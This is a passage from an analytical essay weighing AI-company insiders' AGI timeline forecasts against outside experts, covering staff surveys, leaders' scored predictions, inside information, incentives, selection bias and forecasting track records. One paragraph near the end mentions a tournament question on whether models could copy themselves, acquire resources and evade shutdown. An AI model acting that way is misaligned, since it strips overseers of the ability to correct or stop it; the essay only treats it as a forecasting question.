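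The samples also differ in quality. The polling firm used an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. It asked half the respondents about 2027 and half about 2030, so the 39% comes from roughly 5,500 people. The staff survey was an unweighted internal poll, open for four days and covering every department, so it includes people who have never trained a model. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's headcount in November at more than 5,000, so about a quarter of the staff answered, or somewhat more if the company was smaller in August. Employees who find the subject exciting were probably more likely to reply. But even if every Anthropic employee who didn't respond disagreed, about a quarter of the company would still expect a Nobel-level discovery.

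The question about people's own jobs exaggerates the disagreement. Many of Anthropic's staff write software, which AI does unusually well, while American workers include nurses, cooks and electricians. The two groups could hold the same view of AI's future and still give very different answers about their own work. Comparing Anthropic's staff with American programmers would be more informative.

Sacher and colleagues also used Anthropic's economic model to calculate the growth that each person's answers imply. The median employee's answers imply US economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's imply 5.4%. An economy growing at 17.1% a year doubles in less than four and a half years, which would be transformative by almost any definition. But the staff did not forecast that growth themselves, and much of it seems to come from the model, because even the public's fairly modest expectations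 produce 5.4%. The experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed forecast only about 4%, even assuming very capable AI.

Anthropic's researchers attribute the gap to experience, an explanation that gives a companion article on Anthropic's *Economics* page its title, *Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future*. Staff use the newest models every day and save more time with them. Both groups reason similarly about the consequences, in that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, to much the same degree in each group. The explanation is plausible, but people who already expected rapid progress were also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and a single survey can't separate the two causes. Surveying new employees in their first week and again a year later would help.

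When the polling firm repeated its survey of the public in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question. OpenAI had announced its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem between the two polls, but it is not known how many respondents had heard of it.

### Leaders' dates and the experts'

Company leaders' statements address AGI more directly than any staff survey does, but each leader means something different by the term. In the table below, the dates for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) account for the panel's 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

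| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | By the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2026 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields | Possibly within 1–2 years, possibly much later |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AGI, not defined | Probably before January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | About 50% by 2030 |
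| Median LEAP expert, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | About 20% by 2039, about 40% by 2050 |

Hassabis is the most cautious of the four leaders and the only one who gives a usable probability. The median LEAP expert gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039, and so must give it less than 20% by 2030. Hassabis therefore considers AGI by 2030 at least two and a half times as likely as the median expert does. The real disagreement is probably larger, because Hassabis means a machine with every human cognitive ability, which is harder to build than LEAP's machine that beats good professionals at 90% of their office tasks.

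The comparison with Amodei is much less clear. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be considerably further out. That is consistent with either a 10% or a 60% chance within two years. He also says there is "a strong chance it could be very soon", which suggests a higher probability, but he doesn't give a figure. Leaders' statements are often quoted as if the earliest date were the expected one.

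Anthropic has turned an earliest possible date into a forecast. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. Five months later, the company cited that essay in recommendations to the White House and said it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027".

LEAP's first report found no systematic differences between the forecasts of its computer scientists, economists, industry members and policy specialists. This suggests that working in AI is not enough to make people expect AGI soon, and that the gap between company leaders and LEAP is not simply one between industry and universities. But so few of LEAP's industry members worked at the leading companies that it provides very little evidence about whether ordinary frontier researchers agree with their chief executives. Anthropic's survey suggests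 that most researchers at that one company are at least optimistic.

### Predictions that have come due

A few insider predictions can now be compared with events. A hit rate calculated from them would be unreliable, because the sample is tiny and includes only predictions that became famous, usually for being bold. They are more useful for seeing how such predictions go right or wrong.

| Prediction | Made | Due | What it concerned | Position in December 2026 |
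|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | All programming, as worded | Missed in general; reached at Anthropic, perhaps late |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | The company's own research | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | March 2024 | End of 2025 | What AI can do | Missed |
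| Anthropic: powerful AI | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | What AI can do | Partly met, still open |
| Hassabis: a Millennium Prize problem close to solved | January 2025 | No date | Mathematics | Two solved, by other companies |

Amodei made the prediction about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said that a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away, and that within twelve months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code". He did not limit this to Anthropic, and as a statement about programming everywhere, it was wrong. Early in 2026, after the first deadline had passed, Google, which has not been slow to adopt AI, said that AI agents wrote about half of its code.

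The prediction came much closer to being right at Anthropic. In October 2025 Amodei said that it was already "absolutely true" inside the company and at some of its customers, which would make it about a month late. According to Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that September, a year after the later deadline. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) cites a company report from the same month that puts Claude's share of merged code at over 80%. The two figures may cover different months or count different things. Outsiders can tell only that Anthropic reached 90% between one month and one year late.

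AI writing 90% of code is also a smaller change than it sounds. In an August 2025 survey, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of it (Anthropic, 2025). They also said 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Such extra work raises AI's share of the code without replacing code that people used to write. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, engineers in mid-2026 were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. If AI wrote 90% of that, people would still be writing 80% as much code as before (0.1 × 8 = 0.8).

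In October 2025 Altman announced a goal that concerned only OpenAI's own research. The company aimed to have "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, though he added that it might "totally fail". In September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI declared the first goal met. No outsider had agreed beforehand on what an intern must be able to do, so the claim rests on OpenAI's own judgment.

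OpenAI's later figures give some idea of what it means by an intern. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, it estimated that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Completing just under half of their half-day tasks without help might be acceptable for a human intern. The target was still informative, because OpenAI set it eleven months in advance, before such a system existed, and then produced something that at least resembles one.

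Musk has repeatedly changed his predicted dates. In July 2020 he expected AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. In 2022 he said he would be "surprised if we don't have AGI" by 2029. In March 2024 he said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", and in January 2026 he predicted the same by the end of 2026 or 2027. The first and third predictions failed, since AI still could not match a top player at the card game on Cotra's list as late as August 2026. In the 22 months between March 2024 and January 2026, Musk's deadline moved back by one to two years, so the milestone stayed about as far away as before. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys also kept predicting milestones a similar round number of years away, over longer periods.

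Amodei's earliest date has also slipped, though by less, from 2026 in the first essay to 2027 or 2028 in the second. The company's own forecast, late 2026 or early 2027, has a few months left. Existing systems already meet some of Amodei's definition of powerful AI, since they can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. But the definition also requires them to be better than the most capable people in the world at anything a person can do remotely, and to work independently for weeks like "a smart employee". At Anthropic, people still have to direct the agents and check their work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If agents still need this much supervision in spring, the company's forecast will have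 been too early, though perhaps not by much.

Hassabis was right in substance when he said in January 2025 that a Millennium Prize problem was close to being solved. Many experts would have called the claim marketing at the time, and LEAP's panellists later disagreed about how seriously to take it. The Navier-Stokes solution followed twenty months later, and the Riemann proof in November 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that on the same day mathematicians announced a separate proof of a more general version, found without AI. If Hassabis meant that Google DeepMind would be first, he was wrong about that. The Clay Institute has not yet awarded a prize for either problem.

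### Their own work and everyone else's

One explanation for these results is that insiders know their own company much better than the rest of the economy. This fits the forecast about code, since Anthropic could give its engineers the newest model the day it was ready, while a bank has to approve the software, protect its data and retrain its programmers. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) makes the broader point that adoption is often slower than people in the technology industry predict.

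Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, describes the same delay. Zhao reports in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* that McCrory was asked to account for it at a Harvard event in September 2026, when US unemployment was still 4.1% and productivity had not surged, although the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every four to seven months. McCrory said that firms must first pay to reorganise themselves and get their data into a form that AI can use. McCrory estimated from customers' use of existing models that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth as the gains spread over a decade. This is a large effect, but far below the 17.1% growth that the staff's answers imply. The two figures are compatible only if models improve enormously by 2030 and other companies adopt them far faster than they have so far.

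The distinction explains less about the other predictions. Musk's failed dates were about what AI would be able to do, so slow adoption doesn't explain why they failed. Leaders also don't always judge their own companies well. In April 2019 Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure", but in 2020 it had none. Hassabis's remark was about neither a company's work nor the economy, and it held up better than most.

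Ordinary firms have also misjudged how quickly they would adopt AI. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares the plans American businesses reported to the Census Bureau with what they did between 2023 and 2026. At first they adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. These insiders' predictions improved after they had made several and seen the results, which nobody has been able to do with AGI.

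The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend as much on how much control the forecaster had over the outcome as on whose work was being forecast. OpenAI chose its target, assigned the computing power and judged the result. Anthropic decides how its engineers write code. Neither controls whether hospitals, courts and building firms reorganise around AI, and transformative AI depends on that unless AI can bring about the change by itself. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic, where AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee in August 2026, could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. It may indicate the direction correctly, but CTB with Zhou Zhou report that even at Anthropic, which has strong reason to remove delays, those agents spent 80% of their time waiting for a person to reply.

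## How much weight company insiders should get

Leaders and staff of AI companies expect AGI within a few years, while most outside experts think it is decades away. Too few of the insiders' predictions can be checked yet to show which group forecasts better. How much weight insiders should get therefore depends on what they know that others don't, and on what else might lead them to predict AGI soon.

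### What insiders can see

The case for trusting insiders starts with their access to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from more than two dozen sources that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. One of these, a research version of Claude, produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Companies also commonly use models internally before releasing them. A later revision of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as apparent examples.

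But Buck Shlegeris points out in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that companies keep some projects from their own staff and that employees, like everyone else, have to wait for news of competitors. ChatGPT's success surprised even its builders, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 surprised most employees of American companies. Seeing unreleased models also doesn't settle the question of AGI, since these models do not yet surpass people in virtually every field, according to Mills.

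Insiders also know how fast research is going. This matters because AI could speed up AI research well before the public sees a new product. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the extent of automation in AI research among the things outsiders most need to know. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some figures, but they choose what to measure.

Private knowledge of research can also point to later dates. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that more trial-and-error training on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. An outsider without that information would have been too optimistic. A commenter on the same essay adds that companies work on ideas for years before anyone knows whether they will work. Employees therefore know which ideas their company is pursuing, but not which ones will succeed.

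The third kind of private knowledge concerns computing power. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from companies and universities, 11 of whom raised computing power as a possible limit on automating AI research. Insiders know how large the next training run will be and how their company divides its chips between research and customers. A company's total computing power is much harder to hide, because data centres are enormous and take a long time to build.

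### How long the lead lasts

Shlegeris measures the value of inside information by asking how far ahead a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful as a job at a frontier company. In May 2026 he estimated 2.5 months, close to the median answer of the company staff he asked. His estimate concerns information that helps make AI safe, which is broader than information about dates. He also talks to company researchers all the time, so insiders' lead over an ordinary economist or academic is probably longer.

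Individual cases range from one month to almost a year.

| Case | Gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-4: from the end of its main training to release | About 7 months |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model: from its known existence inside the company to release | 10 months |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview: from internal use to published test results | 1 month |
| Mythos Preview on hacking tasks: lead over the trend | About 7 months |
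| Best open-weight models: lag behind closed ones, overall index | 4 months |
| The same lag on tests with unpublished questions | 8–10 months |

The first three rows come from Shlegeris, and the next two from Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos and Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models. The last is from *How far behind are open models?*, which puts the lag at only 4–6 months on public tests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, help show how long a lead the companies' secret methods give them. If developers with less computing power can match a frontier model within a year, those methods cannot give a lead of many years. This evidence is imperfect because open-weight developers often train on the outputs of closed models, which lets them catch up without discovering the methods.

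The lead of companies' internal models over their public ones may be growing. Shlegeris expected competition to shorten it at first, and automated research to lengthen it later. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that as progress speeds up, a gap of the same number of months will mean a bigger difference in capability. He also expects the gap to lengthen, because preparing a model for the public takes work on safeguards, cloud partnerships and legal questions that doesn't help a company's own research. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to keep more of the most capable coding and research systems to themselves.

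However, a company can disclose what a model can do while keeping it private. Anthropic announced the Riemann proof without releasing the model that found it. Outsiders can't test that model, but they can take the proof into account in their forecasts.

Even a one-year lead in information is short compared with a disagreement of decades. If private information were the main reason for the disagreement, outsiders would move sharply towards the insiders' dates once it became public. Most of what company staff knew about their models in mid-2025 was probably public by spring 2026. Over those nine months, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale. Researchers did bring their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forward by 13 years after ChatGPT and GPT-4, but that still left it 24 years away. Most of the disagreement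 must therefore be about how to interpret evidence that both groups have.

Inside information matters more for shorter forecasts. A lead of two and a half months covers about a fifth of a one-year forecast, but only a twentieth of a four-year one. Forecasts of what the best models will be able to do next summer should therefore give a lot of weight to the people training them.

### What happened when analysts had classified information

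Intelligence agencies offer a rare test of whether access to secrets improves forecasts. During the IARPA tournament, American intelligence analysts with access to classified information forecast some of the same events as members of the public. According to a popular account, superforecasters beat the analysts by 30%.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Arb Research, 2022) found that the evidence doesn't support the claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts. The 30% advantage belonged to a formula that selected and weighted forecasters from the wider public pool, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts' forecasts came from a small prediction market. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well, and a plain average of the public's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Good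 Judgment later acknowledged that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

So the way of combining forecasts mattered at least as much as access to classified information. The analysts may also have been answering questions outside their specialities, which would make that information look less useful than it is. A commenter on Arb's review pointed to experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information because they assumed it was better. An outsider who hears that a company has "something amazing" in its laboratory could easily make the same mistake.

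Expertise may help more in forecasting machine learning than in forecasting geopolitics. Arb thought this might be a reason to recruit machine-learning practitioners who enjoy forecasting instead of generalists, but gave the idea only 40% confidence.

### Money and reputation

AI companies need investors and talented recruits, and both are easier to attract if AGI seems close. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Several sceptical interviewees thought this gives the companies an incentive to exaggerate how close AGI is.

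In an online debate about whether to listen to AI executives, one participant compared them to tobacco executives talking about the safety of tobacco. Another replied that it seems perfectly reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. The car comparison is closer, because both questions are about what engineers will be able to build. But car makers might exaggerate too, if it would bring them subsidies.

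The incentive applies mainly to what leaders say in public. Employees who answer an internal poll can't raise the value of their shares by exaggerating, unless they expect the company to publish the results. Some insiders also say things that could cost their employers money. Many of the employees described by Mills believe their companies' best models are too dangerous to release, and some want training to stop. Statements against one's interest usually deserve more trust, although a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it.

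Leaving a company removes some of the incentives, so former employees are a useful comparison. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and in early 2026 his median date for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was still 2030. His salary no longer depends on OpenAI, but his reputation now rests partly on forecasting that such AI will arrive soon. Before he joined OpenAI, he had published a scenario of rapid AI progress up to 2026, so his views may have led him to the company rather than come from working there.

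In interviews by Field and colleagues, most current company researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research, academics more often saw major obstacles, and the four former frontier-company researchers had mixed views. The more company optimism depends on money, the more former employees should sound like academics rather than their old colleagues. Four people are too few to show how much money matters, and some may have left because they already disagreed with their colleagues.

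Academics have incentives too, but theirs favour scepticism. One professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of academic culture, and that people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A doctoral student said that anyone who talks about AI rapidly improving itself risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a frontier company thought that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding. Incentives may therefore make outsiders' dates too late, just as they may make insiders' dates too early.

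These interviews are better for explaining views than for measuring how common they are. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations. Claude, an AI model, sorted the transcripts into the categories used to compare groups.

### Who chooses to work there

A company's views can be unrepresentative even if nobody exaggerates. People who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, and interviewees at frontier companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities to join these companies. There they talk regularly with coworkers who mostly agree with them, so their errors are likely to be correlated. Employees who are sure their company has found the way forward may also pay less attention to research done elsewhere.

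AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* tries to estimate the size of this bias, using the old collection of public predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed. In that collection, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher in other areas. People outside the field gave dates several decades later still, though that group was small and hard to define.

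If a person's forecast for AGI depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on unrelated traits such as optimism, and optimists are more likely to enter the field, then its members will give earlier dates than equally well-informed people chosen at random. Suppose 100 equally informed researchers expect AGI in 40 years on average, and the ten most optimistic, who average 20 years, all move into AGI research. The remaining 90 then average about 42 years, only two years later than the original average, while the ten who moved are 20 years earlier. AI Impacts similarly concludes that most of the bias is probably in the smaller, selected group.

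In the real data, the two groups also differ in expertise, and AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more. AI Impacts accepts this and treats the gap between the groups as an upper limit on the effect of selection. Wishful thinking and self-interest would also make AGI researchers' dates earlier, so selection would explain less of the gap. However, the gap is not an upper limit if expertise leads people to give later dates. If studying AGI closely adds ten years to a person's forecast, a 20-year gap would imply a selection effect of 30 years.

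The study offers little direct evidence about companies in 2026. It includes only 13 statements made by AGI researchers since 2000, at a time when AGI was unfashionable and had little money in it. Many people now join frontier companies for the pay or the computing power, which could weaken selection, but the interviewees' remarks about believers suggest that it has not disappeared.

The 20-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the old data also can't be added directly to today's forecasts. Adding it to an insider's forecast of four years would give 24, which assumes that selection explains the entire difference between this much shorter forecast and outside opinion. Using a ratio makes more sense. If AGI researchers in the old data typically said 25 years and other AI researchers said 45, the ratio would be 1.8. Expertise presumably explains some of that difference,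 so multiplying today's insider forecasts by about 1.5 is plausible, but so is hardly correcting them at all.

### Knowledge of AI and knowledge of the economy

Working at an AI company teaches much more about what AI can do than about how it will change society. A frontier-company researcher told Field and colleagues that the companies have far less expertise in every other field than they have in AI. Patel thinks AI may be a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish, but notes that labour statistics show no sign that it has happened yet.

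Economists know more than company insiders about how inventions spread, so outsiders deserve more weight on AI's effects than on its capabilities. Their advantage depends on AI spreading through the economy roughly as earlier technologies did. Economists have never seen an invention that could do research by itself, and if AI automates its own adoption, the history of electricity will not be very informative.

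### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations affect a combined date. Insiders expect a milestone in 4 years, and outsiders expect it in 24. The calculation uses the natural logarithm of the number of years, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for both groups. On this scale, insiders' typical error is 0.7, a factor of about 2, and outsiders' is 0.9, a factor of about 2.5.

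Inverse-variance weighting gives each group a weight proportional to 1 divided by its squared error. The insiders' share is

w = (1/0.7²) / (1/0.7² + 1/0.9²) = 62%.

The combined number of years, m, then follows from

ln m = 0.62 × ln 4 + 0.38 × ln 24,

which gives about 8 years. With equal errors, the answer would have been about 10, so giving insiders credit for better information brings the date forward by only two years.

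Now suppose that selection and incentives make insiders' timelines too short by a factor of 1.5, so their 4 years should be 6. Nobody knows the true factor, so the calculation also adds an uncertainty of 0.6 to the insiders' error. The squares of independent errors add, so the total is √(0.7² + 0.6²), or 0.92.

| Correction | Insiders' years | Insiders' error | Insiders' weight | Combined years |
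|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.70 | 62% | 7.9 |
| Optimism factor only | 6 | 0.70 | 62% | 10.1 |
| Added uncertainty only | 4 | 0.92 | 49% | 10.0 |
| Both | 6 | 0.92 | 49% | 12.2 |

Uncertainty about the insiders' bias has as much effect here as the bias itself. Someone who thinks insiders are probably right on average, but can't rule out a large bias in either direction, should still move their estimate towards the outsiders'.

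The next table starts from the 12-year result and halves or doubles one input at a time.

| Input | Combined years if halved | Combined years if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' error (0.9) | 18 | 8 |
| Outsiders' date (24 years) | 9 | 17 |
| Insiders' date (4 years) | 9 | 17 |
| Optimism factor (1.5) | 9 | 17 |
| Insiders' own error (0.7) | 10 | 17 |
| Uncertainty about the optimism factor (0.6) | 11 | 16 |

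The outsiders' error affects the result most, although arguments about insiders are usually about their motives. The assumed outsider error of 0.9, a factor of about 2.5, may be too small, since a change of wording can shift answers by more than that. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the median wait from 24 years to 93, a factor of almost four. Doubling the outsiders' error brings the combined forecast back to 8 years, even with the insiders' forecasts fully corrected.

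The example also corrects only the insiders' dates. If academic caution makes outsiders' dates too late by the same factor of 1.5, with the same uncertainty, the combined figure falls to about 9 years. Discounting insiders' dates because of their incentives while taking academics' dates at face value therefore adds about three years to the estimate.

If only one group has the right theory of AI progress, a date 12 years from now may be less likely than the date either group forecasts. The weights are still useful as rough probabilities that each group has the better theory.

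### Deferring to insiders, to forecasters or to nobody

In 2016, Open Philanthropy deferred to people close to the work by giving more weight to its technical advisers than to surveys. The best argument for this came from a former frontier-company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues, who said that people in the companies remember the objections of two and four years ago and have watched them prove false. This evidence comes from experience rather than secret information, so outsiders could in principle learn the same lesson. It is also selective, because people whose own hopes proved false may have left.

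Others prefer people with good forecasting records. Good Judgment sells forecasts from such people, but its chief executive, Warren Hatch, replied to Arb's review that the best results come from combining superforecasters with experts. Superforecasters have long records, but mostly on geopolitics, and they did worse than the experts on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. A contributor to one forum debate concluded that superforecasters' views on AI should hardly change anyone's mind. A critic replied that superforecasters are still a sensible starting point, and that a few people with better records on AI benchmarks have not earned trust on everything else.

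The same contributor preferred to judge arguments instead of people. When everyone defers to everyone else, a mistake can spread through a community, and nobody remembers where it started. But judging arguments is a problem for readers who can't tell a good technical argument from a bad one. It also leaves out insiders' private evidence, which outsiders can't examine. Another writer drew a more modest conclusion: because informed people keep disagreeing, one should spread one's probability over a wide range of dates.

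Separating insiders' observations from their forecasts makes these approaches easier to combine. An employee who reports that an unreleased model completed a month-long research project deserves roughly as much trust as any witness with a stake in the outcome. The same employee's forecast that AGI will arrive in 2028 depends on a theory about what that observation means, and an outsider who knows about the project can judge the theory too.

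## Whether accuracy on near-term questions carries over to transformative AI

Most readers can't judge a theory of AI progress directly, so they look at the track record of the person who holds it. Accurate forecasts of last year's benchmarks are a reason to trust that person's date for transformative AI only if three conditions hold. The record has to come from skill rather than luck, and few AI forecasters have answered enough questions to establish that. The skill has to extend to forecasts decades ahead. And the same beliefs have to underlie both the benchmark forecasts and the date.

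### Accuracy and long-run views

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This rules out a strong link, but a modest one is still possible. A score on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. Suppose skill had a true correlation of 0.3 with views on risk, but only a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill. The measured correlation would then be 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, about the smallest that a sample of 169 people can distinguish from zero. Many of the questions were also about climate technology or weapons, and the long-run views were about catastrophe, not about when AI would transform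 society.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which is another reason to expect little from the comparison. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. The same pattern would appear if the worried participants expected AI to look harmless for years and then suddenly become dangerous. In either case, the near-term results can't show whether those participants are right.

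AI Digest's survey about 2025 is more relevant to forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI split the respondents into those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and those who expected it later, and compared their scores on the benchmark questions. The early group averaged −0.014 and the later group 0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

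The early group had tended to predict higher benchmark scores. That presumably helped them on the hacking test, where the median forecast was too low, and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified, where it was too high. But nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so most of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about people who think HLMI is fifty years away.

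### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Few old long-range forecasts can be scored, because many were too vague or, as Open Philanthropy notes, depend on information that nobody can now find. The best exception is a small study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research led to the first superforecasters. In 1988 and 1997 he asked a total of 47 people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last questions resolved in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the Brier scores (lower is better).

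| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows assign every case a probability equal to the share of cases that actually changed, which nobody could have known in advance. The base rate's scores also get worse over longer periods, because more countries change in 25 years than in five, so the forecasters' margin over the base rate is a fairer measure than their raw scores. On borders, forecasters' scores were about a third better than the base rate's at ten years, but only about an eighth better at 25. The nuclear specialists' scores were still half as large as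 the base rate's at 25 years.

Forecasting skill can last for decades, and it lasted longer on nuclear proliferation, where specialists knew more to begin with. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear engineering rests on firmer principles than the politics of secession. This is the best evidence for trusting a good short-term forecaster on distant questions, but it is thin, because only three countries became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and the researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. Forecasters also disagree about whether AI progress is more like building a bomb or a secession.

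The same study has a less encouraging result about the use of nuclear weapons in combat, which has no recent precedent. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that it would happen within ten years, and the others gave 13%. It didn't happen, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same forecasts for the next 50 years (29% and 30%) and the next 100 (40% and 42%). The specialists' better record therefore doesn't help anyone choose a long-range forecast.

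The specialists' good record also depended on no one using a nuclear weapon before 2007. If someone had, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. A single event could likewise reverse sceptics' good record on transformative AI.

### The same benchmarks, different dates

Two people can agree about every benchmark and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time of their exchange, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. They differ crucially in how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI.

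Benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real AI research. RE-Bench, for instance, gives an AI system self-contained machine-learning problems with quick feedback, while real research involves code bases with millions of lines and many jobs running at once. The more important forecasters think this difference is, the longer they will expect it to take to get from human-level scores to automated research.

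Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to reach the top score on every such test in 2028, but one expects transformative AI in 2031 and the other in 2053. If they give the same forecast for each test along the way, they will have identical track records in 2028, however many tests there are, because they disagree only about what happens afterwards.

### When a result favours one view

Bayes' rule makes this precise. For two competing views, A and B,

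odds of A over B after a result = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If both views gave the result the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, even if the result surprised everyone else.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group worried about AI catastrophe and a group of sceptics the same questions about the years to 2030. On a question about AI's coding ability, the median worried participant gave 65% and the median sceptic 70%. A "yes" would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 65/70, or 0.93, for the worried group relative to the sceptics. If someone initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right, a "yes" would lower their probability that the worried group is right from 50% to 48%, and a "no" would raise it to 54%.

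Another question was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. The worried group gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics 1%. A "yes" therefore has a ratio of 25 and would move the same person from 50% to 96%. A "no" has a ratio of 75/99 and would move them only to 43%, and even the worried group thought "no" three times as likely as "yes". Questions about dramatic events usually have this limitation, because the answer that would change someone's view most is unlikely to occur.

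Another limitation is that a track record can only help us decide how much weight to give each existing forecast. In the XPT, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. Someone who trusted the groups equally would have said 5%. The benchmark results since then favour the experts by a factor of between 3.7 and 65, depending on how much the results overlap. Even if benchmark accuracy carries over perfectly to AGI, this raises the 5% only to between 7.3% and 8.9%. Justifying a higher number requires a different argument, for example that both groups were too cautious about benchmarks and so were probably too cautious about AGI.

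### Searching for questions that would settle it

The 2023 project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks on it. They disagreed about the chance that human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, would begin by 2100 because of AI.

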